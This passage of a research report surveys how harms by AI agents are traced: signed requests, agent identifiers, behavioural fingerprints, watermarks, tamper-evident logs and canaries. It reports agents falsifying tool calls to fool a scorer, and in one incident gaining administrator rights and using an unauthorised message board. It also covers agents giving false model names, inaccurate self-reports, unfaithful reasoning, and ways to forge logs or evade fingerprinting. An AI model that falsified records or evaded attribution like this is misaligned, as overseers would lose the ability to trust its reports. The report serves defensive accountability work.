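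| Delegation token | cleaner/run-7731, for planner/run-7702, for dana | The same, but the entry also shows whose authority was behind the command |

Even the fullest entry leaves out Checker, whose report that nobody was using the table may have led Cleaner to delete it. Checker delegated nothing, so it isn't in the delegation chain. Delegation tokens record authority, so an investigator also needs transcripts and a provenance graph to find out what influenced the decision. The entry also doesn't show that Dana, who asked for a tidy database, wanted the customer table deleted.

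### Signing requests to other companies' websites

All of this works inside one organisation, which can issue its own credentials. A website that receives a request from an unknown agent has not issued it any credentials. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), an IETF draft from engineers at Cloudflare and Google, proposes that agents sign their web requests. Each request carries three extra headers: the signature, a list of what the signature covers and when it expires, and a web address where the sender publishes its public keys. The website fetches the keys, checks the signature and logs the address as the sender's identifier.

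A valid signature proves that someone holding a key published at that address signed the covered parts of the message. The draft states that it doesn't prove who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. A signature can cover as little as the website's name and the address of the keys, in which case anyone who copies it can attach it to a different request to the same site until it expires. The draft recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours. To prove that an agent sent a particular request, an investigator needs a signature that also covers the page, the method and a hash of the content, all of which are optional.

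A request may have two signatures. In the draft's example, Alice's agent uses a browser that another company runs. The agent signs the request, and the browser company then signs both the request and the agent's signature. The website can show that the browser company forwarded a request with the agent's signature on it, but not that Alice's agent authorised the company to act on the agent's behalf. The draft leaves delegation to a later document.

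It also expects the key to belong to the service provider. If a provider signed for all its users' agents with one key, those agents would again share a credential, on a much larger scale, and only the provider's logs could identify the run.

### Identifiers for individual agents

Chan, Kolt and colleagues want each instance of an AI system, such as one chat session, to have an identifier that stays the same across services. One part of the identifier would specify the system and the other the instance. The identifier could link to information such as past incidents and the identifiers of any agents that the instance started or that started it.

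Chan and colleagues give the example of a user whose agent runs telephone scams through sub-agents at several hosting companies. The telephone company asks each sub-agent for its identifier and stores it with the record of the call. After a victim complains, the police trace the call from its record to the sub-agent, then to the parent agent and, with a warrant, to the user. Chan and colleagues concede that the police might also identify the user through internet addresses, but more slowly.

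The scheme depends on the identifier being hard to fake. An attacker might alter it in transit, invent one and claim that a reputable company issued it, or attach a genuine identifier to a different agent. Encryption and digital signatures deal with the first two attacks. Dealing with the third requires binding the identifier to each of the agent's outputs. An agent's link to its parent is easier to break, since a user can start a new agent and paste in the instructions by hand.

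### Adoption and objections

In 2026 these measures are mostly optional. Fingerprint, a company that sells bot detection, reports in its guide *Web Bot Auth* that Cloudflare, AWS and Akamai support signed requests, and that OpenAI, Browserbase and Manus sign theirs. The blog post *web-bot-auth* adds that Google is experimenting with signing, and that the IETF working group was due to submit its specifications by the end of April 2026. The protocol was still a draft in September, and Meunier and Major write that most web requests carry no signature.

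Progress seems slower inside companies, where shared keys are still common. Otsuka and colleagues write that NIST and industry guidelines both treat the lack of a standard format for delegation chains as an obstacle to adoption. Goli (2026), in *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer*, asks for more basic measures, which don't need a new standard: a unique identity for each agent, a named owner, a record of who approved the agent and a list of its credentials.

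*AIP* added little delay, so speed is probably a weak objection to the cryptography. Fitting it to existing systems is likely to be a bigger obstacle, because every service along the chain has to accept the new tokens and log their contents.

Stolen keys are a more serious problem. The signed-request draft has no way to revoke a key. The owner can remove it from the published list, but websites will accept it until their saved copies of the list expire, after a day in the draft's example. Until then, a thief's requests would look exactly like the owner's. Chan and colleagues worry that investigators who rely too heavily on identifiers will accuse innocent users, who may lack the expertise to show where the system failed. They conclude that an identifier should not be the only evidence in an investigation.

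Attribution also conflicts with privacy. An identifier that follows an agent across services lets companies or governments track its user too. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, add that less anonymity could discourage whistleblowers and put people at risk of having their personal details published. They suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the user's identity and disclose it only when needed, much as internet providers do in criminal investigations. Meunier and Major advise against tying a key to an individual and prefer keys that stand for a company or a role. This protects users, but a website's evidence can then identify only the company.

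The hardest agents to deal with are those that never register. A website can't tell from an unsigned request whether the sender is a person, an ordinary program or a hidden agent. People who run agents on their own hardware may have no identifier to show, and others can use someone else's. Chan, Kolt and colleagues suggested in 2024 that services could limit visitors without identifiers, and use tests that distinguish humans from machines to decide which visitors must show one. Those tests have since become much less effective. In the 2026 trial by Fayolle and colleagues, OpenClaw and Claude's Chrome extension, both running Claude Sonnet 4.5, got past every defence on the decoy websites. Browser details could still be used to distinguish the agents from people, but again only to identify the product.

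Registration is therefore likely to help most with accidents, where the operator has nothing to hide. Operators who mean harm have good reason not to register, so tracing them takes evidence that doesn't depend on their cooperation. For example, Chocron and colleagues propose placing distinctive text where an agent will read it, so that the agent's vendor can later find that text in its logs.

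## Can an agent be recognised by how it behaves?

An agent's behaviour can help to identify it even when it carries no identifier and connects through someone else's address. Agents click links, run commands, write text and pause between steps, and different models tend to do these things differently. A behavioural fingerprint is a pattern in wording, timing or choice of actions that helps to identify a model or an agent. Connection fingerprints such as JA4 identify networking software, but a behavioural fingerprint can also reflect the model's decisions.

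### Building and testing a fingerprint

Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026), in *Known By Their Actions*, fingerprinted agents that browse the web. They connected 14 models to the same harness, the program that carries out a model's actions, and had each model look up facts on Wikipedia and shop on Amazon. A script added to the pages recorded clicks, scrolls and key presses. They reduced each visit to 41 numbers, such as the average pause between clicks, how far down the page the agent scrolled, and the share of clicks that landed on links. They used half of the tasks to train a classifier, a program that learns which numbers go with which model, and tested it on tasks it had not seen.

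Their score, macro F1, penalises both missed visits and false matches, and averages the result over the models. A perfect classifier would score 100%, and random guessing among 14 models would score about 7%. The result depended heavily on how closely the test resembled the training:

| Difference between training and testing | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| New tasks of the same kind | 73–79% |
| A different kind of task on the same website | 41–56% |
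| A different website | 26–30% |
| A different harness (six models, so chance is about 17%) | 10–21% |

Training on visits from both harnesses brought the score back to 74–81%. The fingerprint therefore seems to depend on both the model and the setting it works in, so an investigator needs sample runs from a setting similar to the incident's.

An agent is also harder to identify when there are more candidates. The classifier scored about 97% when choosing between two models and 74–78% when choosing among all 14. Short visits make identification harder too, with an average score of 27% after ten recorded events and 72% after 100.

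All of these tests are "closed-set", meaning that the right answer is always one of the models in the training data. An investigator can't assume that. In an "open-set" test, the classifier also has to detect when a visit came from a model outside its training data. Lugoloobi and colleagues tested this by leaving out one model at a time, and detection was somewhat better than chance for most of the omitted models. But for Seed-2.0-Lite, the easiest model to identify when it was in the training data, detection was worse than chance on three of the four sets of tasks when it was left out. High closed-set accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee that a classifier will detect an unfamiliar model.

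### Identifying a model from its text

Early work identified models by asking them questions. *LLMmap* (2024) sends an application a fixed set of questions chosen to bring out differences between models, and a trained classifier compares the answers with those of known models. According to Lugoloobi and colleagues, *LLMmap* was over 95% accurate across 42 model versions. *Attacks and Defenses Against LLM Fingerprinting* (2025) reached about 94% accuracy with three questions.

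Later tests of LLMmap on harder problems gave much lower figures. In *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested it on 24 models working inside coding agents, and it identified the right one 45–57% of the time. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) used it to trace modified models to the models they came from, and it ranked the right parent first in 5 of 22 cases.

Questioning also requires access to the agent, which the victim of an attack rarely has. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026), in *Say Shibboleth*, got around this by building decoy services to attract attacking agents. An agent had to write something, such as a log entry or a risk assessment, before it could obtain what looked like passwords and keys. The researchers counted sequences of two to five characters in these texts, gave more weight to the rarer ones, and compared the result with a stored average for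 each model.

A classifier using only writing style picked the right model from 15 candidates in 45% of runs on one decoy and 54% on another, compared with about 7% for guessing. When the classifier had not seen the attacker's task before, accuracy was 36% and 54%, and with an unfamiliar harness it was 41% and 51%. Pasquini and colleagues mention an earlier tool, Trace, that identified the model family from typed commands in 98% of sessions, but it was tested in a single scenario and had only seven models to choose from, one per family.

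The decoys also required the agent to state which model it was running. Combining the stated names with writing style raised accuracy to 90–92%. But the names are unreliable evidence, because agents gave at least one false name in about a third of runs. The false name was often that of a retired model, and 13 of the 15 models claimed at some point to be an old version of Claude. The researchers used the first plausible name that wasn't on a list of common false ones.

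That rule failed when the researchers told agents to give an assigned fake name. In a smaller test with six models, agents did so in 92% of the runs with this instruction, and accuracy based on names dropped from 95% to 8%. Accuracy based on writing style fell only from 81% to 77%, though the classifier had already seen the models, harnesses and task in that test. A model name in a log is therefore a lead to check against other evidence, even when no one told the agent to lie.

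### Identifying agents from actions and traffic

The order of an agent's actions can also be distinctive. *Agent trajectories as programs* (Oderinwale, 2026) compared ten coding agents built on older models and matched unseen runs to the right agent 85.7% of the time, against 11.1% for random guessing. For the agent running Claude 4, about 60% of transitions between actions went from reading one file to reading another. Some agents differed in their harness as well as their model, though, and those with rigid harnesses were almost perfectly identifiable. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which ran in the same harness, were hard to tell apart.

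Wang and colleagues got better results by choosing the tasks themselves. They gave coding agents six small jobs designed to show how a model checks its work, recovers from a failure and handles conflicting instructions. In one job, the tests failed once for a temporary reason, and the researchers recorded whether the agent simply retried or looked for the cause. They identified the right model from 24 candidates 91–99% of the time, using separate training data for each of three harnesses.

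They then tested the method with some models missing from the reference set. It correctly accepted and identified 71–76% of runs by known models, but it also matched 12–15% of runs by unknown models to a known one. A variant with a stricter setting reduced false matches to 2.5% and correct identifications to 59%. The method suits a customer who wants to check which model a service is really running. It can't be applied to a past incident, because the investigator has to set the tasks.

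Larger samples make agents easier to recognise. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026) analysed 143,209 runs and found that overall behaviour profiles distinguished agents even across different code repositories and programming languages. However, an investigator may have only one run.

Someone watching the network can find patterns in encrypted traffic, because encryption doesn't hide the packets' size, direction and timing. In *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) identified 50 agents with 86.7% accuracy. The median F1 score per agent stayed above 80% when the test included agents absent from the classifier's training data.

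Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, used the traffic from single conversations to tell ten models apart with 97.7% accuracy. In a separate test, rewording the prompts cut accuracy from 93.2% to 69.5%. Increasing the number of candidate models from 5 to 20 lowered accuracy less, from 98.5% to 92%.

Recognising harmful activity in traffic is a different problem from recognising an agent. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *ANT*, recorded the traffic of 3,114 agent runs and tested 13 methods for picking out the malicious ones. All 13 were more than 90% accurate, but only 20 of the 209 test runs were malicious, so a method that labelled every run harmless would also have been right 90% of the time. Seven methods missed more than half of the malicious runs, and one caught only three of the 20.

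### Copies of the same model

Most of these methods identify a model, a harness or a product. Copies of one model behave in mostly the same ways. In the online shop, for example, Planner, Checker and Cleaner share a model, so even a perfect model fingerprint couldn't distinguish them.

To separate copies, an investigator needs something that differs between them, which may be the harness. Kang and colleagues distinguished six web-browsing products without error in a small controlled test, although three of them ran on the same model. Pasquini and colleagues identified the right harness out of four in 92% of runs, using clues such as how long it let a command run and whether it hid passwords from the model. Neither approach helps if the copies also share a harness.

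Copies of the same model can also be told apart by the tasks they are doing. Pouryousef and colleagues recorded teams of agents that all ran on the same small Llama model. From encrypted traffic, they identified with about 85% accuracy which of ten kinds of task a team was doing. With only one agent's traffic, accuracy was still 67–78%. Accuracy fell from 83% to 52% when the classifier was trained on teams that coordinated differently. In the shop, such evidence might distinguish Cleaner from Checker, but it wouldn't distinguish between ten copies of Cleaner doing the same job.

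Those ten copies would still differ in memory and context, since each has read and written different things. In the experiment by Pasquini and colleagues, an attacking agent running the model Kimi K3 wrote a log entry for one decoy site, then submitted it again for a second site with only the site's name changed. A fresh copy would probably have worded the entry differently, so the repetition suggests that both requests came from one run, or from runs that shared a memory. The repetition identifies the run only if an investigator finds the same text in a transcript. None of the fingerprinting experiments above tried to pick out one run from many copies with the same harness and task.

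### How much a match is worth

Even an accurate fingerprint can produce mostly false matches when there are many suspects. Suppose 1,200 agents were active in an environment, exactly one caused the harm, and no evidence yet points to any particular agent. A fingerprint test matches the culprit 99% of the time and matches each innocent agent 1% of the time.

The expected number of innocent matches is 1,199 × 0.01, or about 12. The culprit adds 0.99 of a match on average. The chance that a given match is the culprit is therefore

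0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 11.99) ≈ 0.076,

or about 8%. People easily confuse this figure with the 99%, which is the chance that the culprit matches, rather than the chance that a matching agent is the culprit. The test is still useful, because reading about 13 transcripts is far less work than reading 1,200. It just can't support an accusation by itself.

A second piece of evidence can change the picture quickly. Suppose the harm required access to a machine that the culprit could certainly reach but only 5% of the innocent agents could. If access has nothing to do with the fingerprint, the 12 innocent matches shrink to 0.6, and the chance that a remaining match is the culprit rises to 62%. A second test as accurate as the first would do even better:

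| Evidence | Culprit's expected matches | Innocent agents' expected matches | Chance that a match is the culprit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint alone | 0.99 | 11.99 | 8% |
| Fingerprint and access to the machine | 0.99 | 0.60 | 62% |
| Fingerprint and a second, independent 99%/1% test | 0.98 | 0.12 | 89% |
| Fingerprint alone, when 300 of the agents share the culprit's model | 0.99 | 305 | 0.3% |

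The last row accounts for the 299 other agents that run on the culprit's model. If the fingerprint identifies the model, they match as often as the culprit does, so the 1% rate applies only to the remaining 900.

Copies also make it hard to find a second test that is independent of the first. Writing style and timing both depend partly on the model, so an innocent copy that matches on one is likely to match on the other, and the second test may add almost nothing. Access records and task assignments are better to combine with a fingerprint because they don't come from the model's habits.

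A 1% false-match rate is also optimistic. At 12%, the lower end of what Wang and colleagues found for unknown models, the same calculation gives about 144 innocent matches. But their figure counts a match to any of 16 known models, so the rate for one particular suspect would probably be lower.

### Marks placed in an agent's choices

An operator can make its agents easier to identify by adding a watermark, a hidden pattern that someone with a secret key can check for. Developers first put watermarks in text, but Wang and colleagues point out that a mark in the text may disappear when the model's response becomes a tool call. Newer designs put the mark in the agent's choice of actions.

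*Agent Guide* (2025) watermarks an agent by making some behaviours slightly more likely than others over many rounds. To avoid changing how the agent behaves, *AgentMark* (2026) has the model list its possible next steps with a probability for each. The watermark affects only how the program draws from that list, so each step remains as likely as before. *TrajMark* (2026) marks coding agents by choosing between paired ways of reading the same file.

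Suppose Cleaner can inspect a file in two ways and is equally likely to use either. The program chooses between them with what looks like a coin toss, but it computes each toss from a secret key and the step number. The choices appear random to anyone without the key, while an investigator who has it can recompute the tosses and compare them with the log. An unmarked agent would match all of the first 20 tosses by chance about once in a million times (1 in 2²⁰).

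If the calculation also includes a run identifier, every copy gets its own pattern. *Session-Bound Behavioral Watermarking for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a mark tied to a session. With 20 choices between two equally likely options, the expected number of false matches among 1,199 innocent agents would be about 0.001, compared with 12 for the fingerprint.

In real runs, a step carries little or no mark when one action is clearly best, because the key has little effect on the choice. In the session-bound design, steps where the agent writes free text, such as search queries, also carry no mark because the agent writes it without using the key. The log must also list the available actions and their probabilities at each step. Log entries may be missing, and *Sequential Behavioral Watermarking for LLM Agents* (2026) addresses this by spreading the mark over transitions between steps.

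Like registration, watermarks depend on the operator's cooperation. In the session-bound design, the agent and the verifier share the key, so anyone who can check the mark could in principle forge it.

### Paraphrase and imitation

People can disguise an agent's habits. *Attacks and Defenses Against LLM Fingerprinting* found that LLMmap was significantly less able to identify a model when its answers were reworded without changing their meaning. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that random delays between actions sharply reduced the accuracy of their classifier, which relied mostly on timing. Telling agents to follow a fixed browsing procedure cut the classifier's score on one set of shopping tasks from 92% to 44%.

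In both cases, retraining the classifier on disguised runs restored most or all of the lost accuracy. But to do this, the investigator must guess the disguise and collect examples of it. Failing to match a run to a model is therefore weak evidence that the model wasn't involved.

A match can also mislead without anyone intending it. Developers often train one model on another's outputs, and Oderinwale found that a model trained this way kept some of the other model's habits. The two differed about half as much as other pairs of models did. Someone could also imitate a model deliberately, including to frame another operator. Wang and colleagues cite work showing that a provider can adjust a weaker model to reproduce another model's fingerprint. Their own method still worked well when they hid the model's name or reworded its final answers, but they did not test it against targeted imitation.

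## What if the records are false or incomplete?

Every method of attribution depends on records, and the software under investigation often wrote them. Sardianos and colleagues write that "the record is produced by the suspects". An agent may have altered its own log, an operator may want to hide a mistake, or an intruder may control the machine that keeps the log.

Records can also mislead when nobody has tampered with them. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied SWE-agent, a widely used coding-agent harness that accepts only one tool call per turn. When a model sent several at once, SWE-agent refused the reply and left both the reply and the refusal out of the transcript. With one model, SWE-agent refused replies for this or a similar reason in 19 of 28 runs, and nothing in the transcripts showed that anything was missing. *Hearsay* also examined the code of 16 agent frameworks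 and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework itself.

### Integrity and completeness

A record has integrity if nobody has altered its contents, and it is complete if nothing is missing. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, illustrates the difference with an invented case. A firm hands over its agent's signed log for March, which lists three emails with attachments to outside addresses. The firm's mail gateway, which a different team runs, shows four such emails from the same account.

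The log passes its integrity checks but has no entry for the fourth email. The agent may have sent it by a route that the log doesn't cover, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the account. To tell which happened, an investigator needs another record, such as the gateway's identifier for the program that sent the email.

*Auditable Agents* (2026) surveyed existing approaches to recording what agents do and found only two that offered any cryptographic protection or way of detecting tampering.

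### A chain of four entries

A hash chain links each log entry to the one before it. For every new entry, the logging program computes a hash from the previous hash and the new text, then stores it next to the entry. With a hash function such as SHA-256, nobody can in practice find a different text that gives the same hash.

The table uses a toy rule that is easy to check by hand. Each entry's text becomes a number (chosen arbitrarily here). To get the entry's hash, the program adds three times the previous hash to that number and keeps the last two digits. The entries come from the night when the online shop lost its customer table.

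| No. | Entry | Number | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 01:50 Planner sends its list of tables | 21 | 3 × 0 + 21 = 21 |
| 2 | 02:03 Checker reads the usage statistics | 40 | 3 × 21 + 40 = 103, so 03 |
| 3 | 02:05 Checker reports that nobody uses the customer table | 65 | 3 × 3 + 65 = 74 |
| 4 | 02:14 Cleaner deletes the customer table | 12 | 3 × 74 + 12 = 234, so 34 |

Suppose someone wants Cleaner to take all the blame and changes entry 3 so that Checker now warns that the table is in use. The new text has the number 66, which gives a hash of 75, but the log still contains 74. If the forger replaces 74 with 75, entry 4 becomes inconsistent, because its hash should then be 37 but is still 34. The forger must therefore recompute every later hash. Anyone who can write to the file can do that, since the hash function is public, and the new chain will pass verification.

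To stop this, the logging program can sign each hash with a private key, so a forger without the key can't produce valid replacements. Or another party, such as the database provider, can keep a copy of the latest hash. If the provider's copy is 34 and the shop's log ends in 37, someone has rewritten the log.

Dropping an entry from the middle also breaks the chain. Without entry 2, entry 3 should have the hash 3 × 21 + 65 = 128, which reduces to 28, but the log contains 74. If each entry carries a sequence number, the jump from 1 to 3 shows the gap as well.

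Dropping entry 4 leaves no such sign, because the other three entries still have the right hashes, signatures and numbers. As *BioFirewall* (2026) notes, a valid chain stays valid when someone cuts off its end, so a verifier needs to get the latest hash and the number of entries from another source. A provider that had recorded "four entries, ending in 34" would notice the loss.

None of this helps if the deletion never reached the logging program, perhaps because Cleaner used a database connection that the program didn't monitor. The log would then contain three entries ending in 74, and the provider's note would match it.

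| Protection | Entry 3 changed | Entry 2 dropped | Entry 4 dropped | Entry 4 never captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence numbers only | Missed | Detected, unless the forger renumbers | Missed | Missed |
| Hash chain only | Detected, unless the forger recomputes the rest | Detected, unless the forger recomputes the rest | Missed | Missed |
| Hash chain with signatures | Detected, unless the forger has the key | Detected, unless the forger has the key | Missed | Missed |
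| Latest hash and count held by another party | Detected | Detected | Detected | Missed |

*Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) tested five kinds of tampering on ten-entry logs that were chained using a secret key. The verifier detected all 500 attempts, which included changing, deleting, reordering and forging entries, but none of the attempts simply removed the newest entry.

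### When someone takes over the logging machine

A secret key protects a log only while the key stays secret, and an intruder who takes over the logging machine may find it. *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) proposes changing the key after every entry. The machine runs the current key through a one-way function to get the next key, then destroys the old one. An intruder who breaks in finds the key for the next entry but can't work backwards to the keys for earlier ones. A trusted second machine stores the starting key, so it can derive all the others and check the log.

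Schneier and Kelsey's method for securing logs protects only the entries a machine wrote before an intruder took it over. After that, the intruder can make the machine write anything. They add that cryptography can reveal that someone deleted entries but can't prevent the deletion.

*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) assumes that the logging machine might be dishonest from the start. The machine must publish a signed summary of the whole log after each new entry. Auditors can then demand proof that a particular entry is still there and that today's log extends yesterday's without changing it. The summaries come from a tree of hashes, which keeps the proofs short. For a log of 80 million entries, proving that one entry is present takes about 3 kilobytes, compared with up to 800 megabytes for an ordinary hash chain. But if the machine can predict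 that nobody will check a certain entry, it can tamper with that entry undetected.

### Events that never reach the log

Zhao proves that no amount of signing or chaining can make up for missing events. Suppose an agent's log for March shows three approved emails. The log, including its hashes and signatures, would be identical whether the agent sent only those three or also sent a fourth without approval and left it out, so nobody could tell from the log alone which happened.

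Showing that an agent broke a rule is easier than showing that it never did. For example, the claim that a person approved every email an agent sent is false if the gateway's log contains an email known to come from the agent and a complete list of approvals has no match for it. To support the claim, an investigator also needs evidence that the agent sent no emails missing from the log.

Events can also go missing by accident. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested a service that approves or refuses each of an agent's tool calls and records its decisions in a hash chain. In one configuration, the database confirmed each entry before saving it to disk. Crashes lost the records of seven decisions that the service had already sent out, with at least one loss in each of five runs. Every chain still passed verification.

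The service normally saves each decision before it answers, and refuses to answer if it can't. Shaw ran this version 70 times with 13 kinds of deliberate fault, such as crashes and full disks. Across 155,946 requests, every decision the service returned was in the chain. Saving first slows the service down. On Shaw's laptop, one customer could get a median of 58.5 decisions per second with acceptable delays, which would be plenty for the shop's three agents but perhaps not for thousands.

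The chain also contained decisions that the requesting software never acted on, so an entry showing that Cleaner was allowed to delete a table doesn't prove that Cleaner deleted it. In 287 cases the software got no answer, and in 4,548 cases the answer came after it had stopped waiting.

### HANSARD's recorders

Most designs leave this gap open. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), for example, describes a tamper-evident log for agents and lists completeness as an explicit non-goal. In their *HANSARD* design, Sardianos and colleagues try to narrow the gap by recording at five points that an agent can hardly avoid:

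- calls to a model
- tool calls
- messages between agents
- writes to memory
- delegation of a task to another agent

The recorders are not agents, and they can't take instructions from the text they record. Their signing keys are stored in a protected part of the processor that the agents can't reach. Each recorder numbers and chains its entries separately for every channel, and continuously publishes summary hashes to a public log that allows only additions. If someone removed Checker's report from the message log, the next message would reveal a gap in the numbering, and the log would no longer match the published hashes.

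Whoever keeps the records may be dishonest. Sardianos and colleagues accept that one organisation can't solve this alone, and they want the vendor, the operator and the tool suppliers to keep separate records. A false entry in one should then conflict with the others.

Before the agents start work, the operator also seals and publishes a "readiness profile". It lists the channels that the recorders cover and any known channels they miss. It also sets out how long the operator will keep the records, what it will save for later replays, and when an alarm should call in a person. An investigator can then distinguish evidence that nobody promised to collect from evidence that has disappeared. If the shop's profile covers messages between agents but Checker's messages are missing, the shop needs to explain why.

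The profile also limits which of *HANSARD*'s four grades of evidence a later finding can reach. Listing the recorded channels and preparing for replays make it possible to describe events (E1) and claim causes (E2). Naming a responsible party (E3) also requires standing agreements with other organisations to share records.

The design can't detect an action that bypasses all five points, such as a message hidden in text that looks innocent. It would also slow the agents down, though nobody has measured by how much. Sardianos and colleagues report no test of the design.

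### Does an outside recorder work?

Dai and colleagues tested the central idea, though not *HANSARD* itself. They ran coding agents in a sandbox that recorded model calls, processes and file changes in its own ledger, outside the harness's control. An automated check then compared the ledger with the harness's transcript to find possible omissions, which appeared only in the ledger, and possible inventions, which appeared only in the transcript.

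The researchers first made a harness write false transcripts, omitting a model reply in 14 runs and adding an invented sentence in another 14. The harness's own hash chain verified in all 28 runs, but comparing the transcripts with the ledger exposed every falsehood. In a harder test, the researchers fixed the rules before making any transcripts, then altered one passage in each of 66 copies. The comparison found 64 of the alterations. In the 84 unaltered transcripts, it reported no invented material, and the omissions it reported were real gaps in SWE-agent's transcripts.

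Reading the transcripts carefully was much less effective. In an earlier set, the best AI reader recognised 49% of altered transcripts and wrongly suspected 5% of the originals. Human readers, by majority vote, recognised 37% and wrongly suspected 10%.

In one experiment, recording only the model calls would not have revealed a false test result. The harness changed a failed result to a pass before showing it to the model, so the false result entered both the transcript and the ledger's record of model calls. The ledger's record of processes still contained the test program's real exit code, which exposed the change in all 11 runs where the test had failed.

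An operator who controls the ledger could rewrite it too. If the vendor still has its own logs, comparing them with the ledger could reveal changes. In this study, the vendor's copies of 708 model calls matched the ledger exactly.

These are strong results for a simple method, but the tasks lasted at most seven minutes. The experiments also didn't cover delegation or messages between agents, which matter most in a shared environment.

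### Can an agent testify about itself?

Agents also describe their own behaviour in reports of what they did and in reasoning text, which suggests why they did it.

Agents' reports of their own actions are often wrong. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) found that an agent had misstated its own actions in 679 (10.3%) of the failures that users described. In one, an agent said it had updated 15 files when it had updated 14. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 20,574 coding sessions in which inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of the misalignment episodes (not of the sessions). False reports can also spread between agents. The same paper quotes Anthropic's admission that its model Opus 5 may pass on claims from sub-agents without checking them. If Cleaner tells Planner that it made a backup, and Planner repeats this to the engineer, the two reports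 still have only one source.

Investigators can check a report against the tool calls and the state of the files. Reasoning text is harder to check, because no log records why a model chose an action. Researchers often test it by planting a hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) adds a line to a multiple-choice question saying that a Stanford professor favours a certain wrong answer. If the hint changes the model's answer but the reasoning never mentions the professor, the reasoning has left out something that affected the answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) summarises a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models that relied on a hint mentioned it less than 20% of the time.

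Yet the written reasoning can affect what the model does. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) gave two small models pairs of log files that differed in which file was locked, and swapped the reasoning within each pair. The agent's action followed the reasoning even when the reasoning didn't fit the facts. With the reasoning held fixed, changing the log altered whether the agent moved the file in at most two of more than 100 pairs.

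These results are compatible because a hint may shape the reasoning without appearing in it, and the reasoning may then determine the action. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) raises another possibility, that the model gets its answer directly from the prompt and the reasoning merely fits that answer. The exact percentages need caution because *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) found that the measured rate of mismatch between agents' stated and actual decisions varied tenfold with the method of extracting the stated decision from the text.

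Suppose Cleaner writes in its reasoning, "Checker reports that nobody uses this table, so I can delete it." This is reasonable evidence that Cleaner had decided to delete the table, but weaker evidence that Checker's report was the reason. *HANSARD*'s rule against treating such statements as testimony seems right for a final finding, but investigators can still use the statement as a lead and replay the run without Checker's report. An agent that expects an investigation might also write reasoning to excuse itself, so remarks that incriminate an agent probably deserve more weight than remarks that clear it.

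AI tools that read transcripts for investigators may blur these distinctions. In the experiments by Dai and colleagues, AI readers overstated by 18 to 55 percentage points the share of their evidence that rested on something other than the agent's own words.

### Falsified transcripts in a real incident

Agents have falsified records in a real incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), by two staff members of the evaluation group and a researcher from Redwood Research, examined OpenAI's transcripts from the Hugging Face intrusion. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts (roughly 7%) contained falsified tool calls, which misrepresented what the agent had run.

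The agents were apparently trying to fool an automated scorer that they wrongly believed would read their transcripts. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents' reasoning never mentioned deceiving people. An investigator may therefore find false evidence that agents created without an investigation in mind.

All the falsified calls the investigators found were small, obvious tests. In one, the recorded output plainly didn't match the recorded command. The figure of 96 came from an automated search by OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, which missed some known cases, so the true number is probably somewhat higher. The investigators also looked for subtler or more extensive falsification and found none, but they couldn't rule it out. They argue that if agents had learned to hide their tampering completely, some half-successful attempts should also have turned up. This argument is sensible, but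 it assumes the agents' methods improved gradually.

Sealing these transcripts with a hash chain would not have helped, because the entries were false when the system wrote them. A separate record of the programs that ran would have been more likely to reveal the falsification, provided that the agents couldn't interfere with it too. The agents' reasoning was useful evidence. They showed little interest in disguising it, for reasons METR couldn't explain, and one agent noted there that its falsification test had worked.

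METR also checked whether the transcripts were complete. The agents had been communicating through an unauthorised message board, so the investigators took a random sample of 100 messages and tried to find the action behind each one in the transcripts. They concluded that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. But most transcripts were missing a small part of the run, so the actual coverage was a little over 90%.

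The message board was a record that agents could have altered. The investigators saw agents try to edit or delete messages, but saw none succeed. However, agents had gained administrator rights over the system that hosted the board by 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied it. METR thinks it unlikely that agents changed the board in any way that mattered, but could not rule it out.

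## How is an agent traced to the person or company that runs it?

METR could check OpenAI's transcripts for gaps and forgeries because OpenAI shared them. Someone who gets threats from an unknown agent has no transcript to check and doesn't know which company to ask for one.

Chocron and colleagues trace this problem to the split in the evidence: the victim sees the agent's acts but not the account behind them, and the vendor sees the account but not the acts. A scam and an honest sales pitch may look much alike in the vendor's log of model calls, and nothing there tells the vendor which of its sessions contacted the person who complained. (A session is the series of model calls that belong to one conversation or task.)

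### Placing a canary

Chocron and colleagues propose linking an agent to an account with the model's vendor by using a canary, distinctive content placed where the agent will read it. The agent's program passes the canary to the model, so it ends up in the vendor's log next to the account. Unlike agent identifiers, this method doesn't require anyone to register an agent in advance.

The protocol has five parties: the operator, the agent, the vendor, the victim and an authority, such as a police force or an approved company. The victim reports the harm, and the authority investigates on the victim's behalf. Only an authority may ask the vendor for a trace.

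Suppose an unknown agent texts an online shop's customers, claims that a parcel is stuck at customs, and asks for a fee. One customer goes to the police, and the trace then takes four steps:

1. The police choose a canary and get the agent to read it. At 14:05 an officer, replying as the customer, mentions an invented order reference, "HX-4471-QB".
2. They send a request with the reference and the time to each vendor that takes part, since they don't know which one hosts the model.
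3. Each vendor searches the text that its customers' sessions sent to a model within a few minutes of 14:05.
4. If a vendor finds the reference, its staff review the match. They may deal with the operator themselves, for instance by sending a warning, or give the account details to the police if the law allows it.

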